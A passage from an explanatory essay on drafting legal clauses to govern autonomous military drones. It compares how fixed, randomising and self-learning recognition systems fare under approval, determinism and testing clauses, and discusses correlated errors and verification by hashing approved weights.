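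The words "conditions like those of the planned attack" are essential because without them a state could use the drone's average rate over a year to justify flying it in a blizzard. In a year when a tenth of the scenes have snow, that average is about 4.5%.

The clause has a similar gap when applied to the second drone. Suppose the drone mistakes a civilian boat for a warship in 1% of encounters on the northern route, which crosses open water, and in 8% on the southern route, which passes a fishing harbour. Its average error rate is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 8% = 3.8%, which satisfies the clause. But two in five flights would take the southern route, which the clause would forbid if the drone always took it. The drafters can close the gap by adding "for every course of action that the software may choose". The drone could then still choose its route at random, but only from routes that each pass the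 test.

The tests of the third drone cover only the weights it launches with, so after its first adjustment it runs on untested weights. A commander should therefore not launch it under clause C unless its designers have limited the learning so tightly that testers can cover every state it could reach. That might be possible if the drone adjusts only a single brightness correction between two fixed values, but it is hardly possible if the whole network can change.

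| Clause | Frozen recogniser | Controller that randomises | Model that learns in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: no change without approval | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| B: same data, same commands | Permitted | Forbidden, unless the starting number counts as stored data | Permitted |
| C: tests in like conditions | Permitted in summer, forbidden in snow | Permitted on the average, forbidden if each route must pass | Forbidden, unless tests cover every state it can reach |

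One weakness of Clause C, which the table does not show, is that it limits the rate of mistakes for one drone, while a commander may launch twenty. If the drones tend to make the same errors, the average number of mistakes is the same as if their errors were independent, but the mistakes happen together, and twenty lorries could be wrongly destroyed in one afternoon. The law refers to the civilian harm an attack "may be expected" to cause, which does not settle whether limiting the average is enough. Drafters concerned about this could limit how many drones with the same network may attack before a person has looked at the results of the first.

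Checking compliance from outside is also a problem, and states have already raised objections. Türkiye asked the Geneva group to record that nothing in the report requires a country to share source code or training data. Inspectors could check clause A without either. A state could deposit a short code, or hash, of the approved weights, and inspectors could compare it with one taken from a drone in the field. The hash reveals practically nothing about the network. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the drone flies with the file they were shown, and checking clause C would require test results that a government may be even less willing to hand over.
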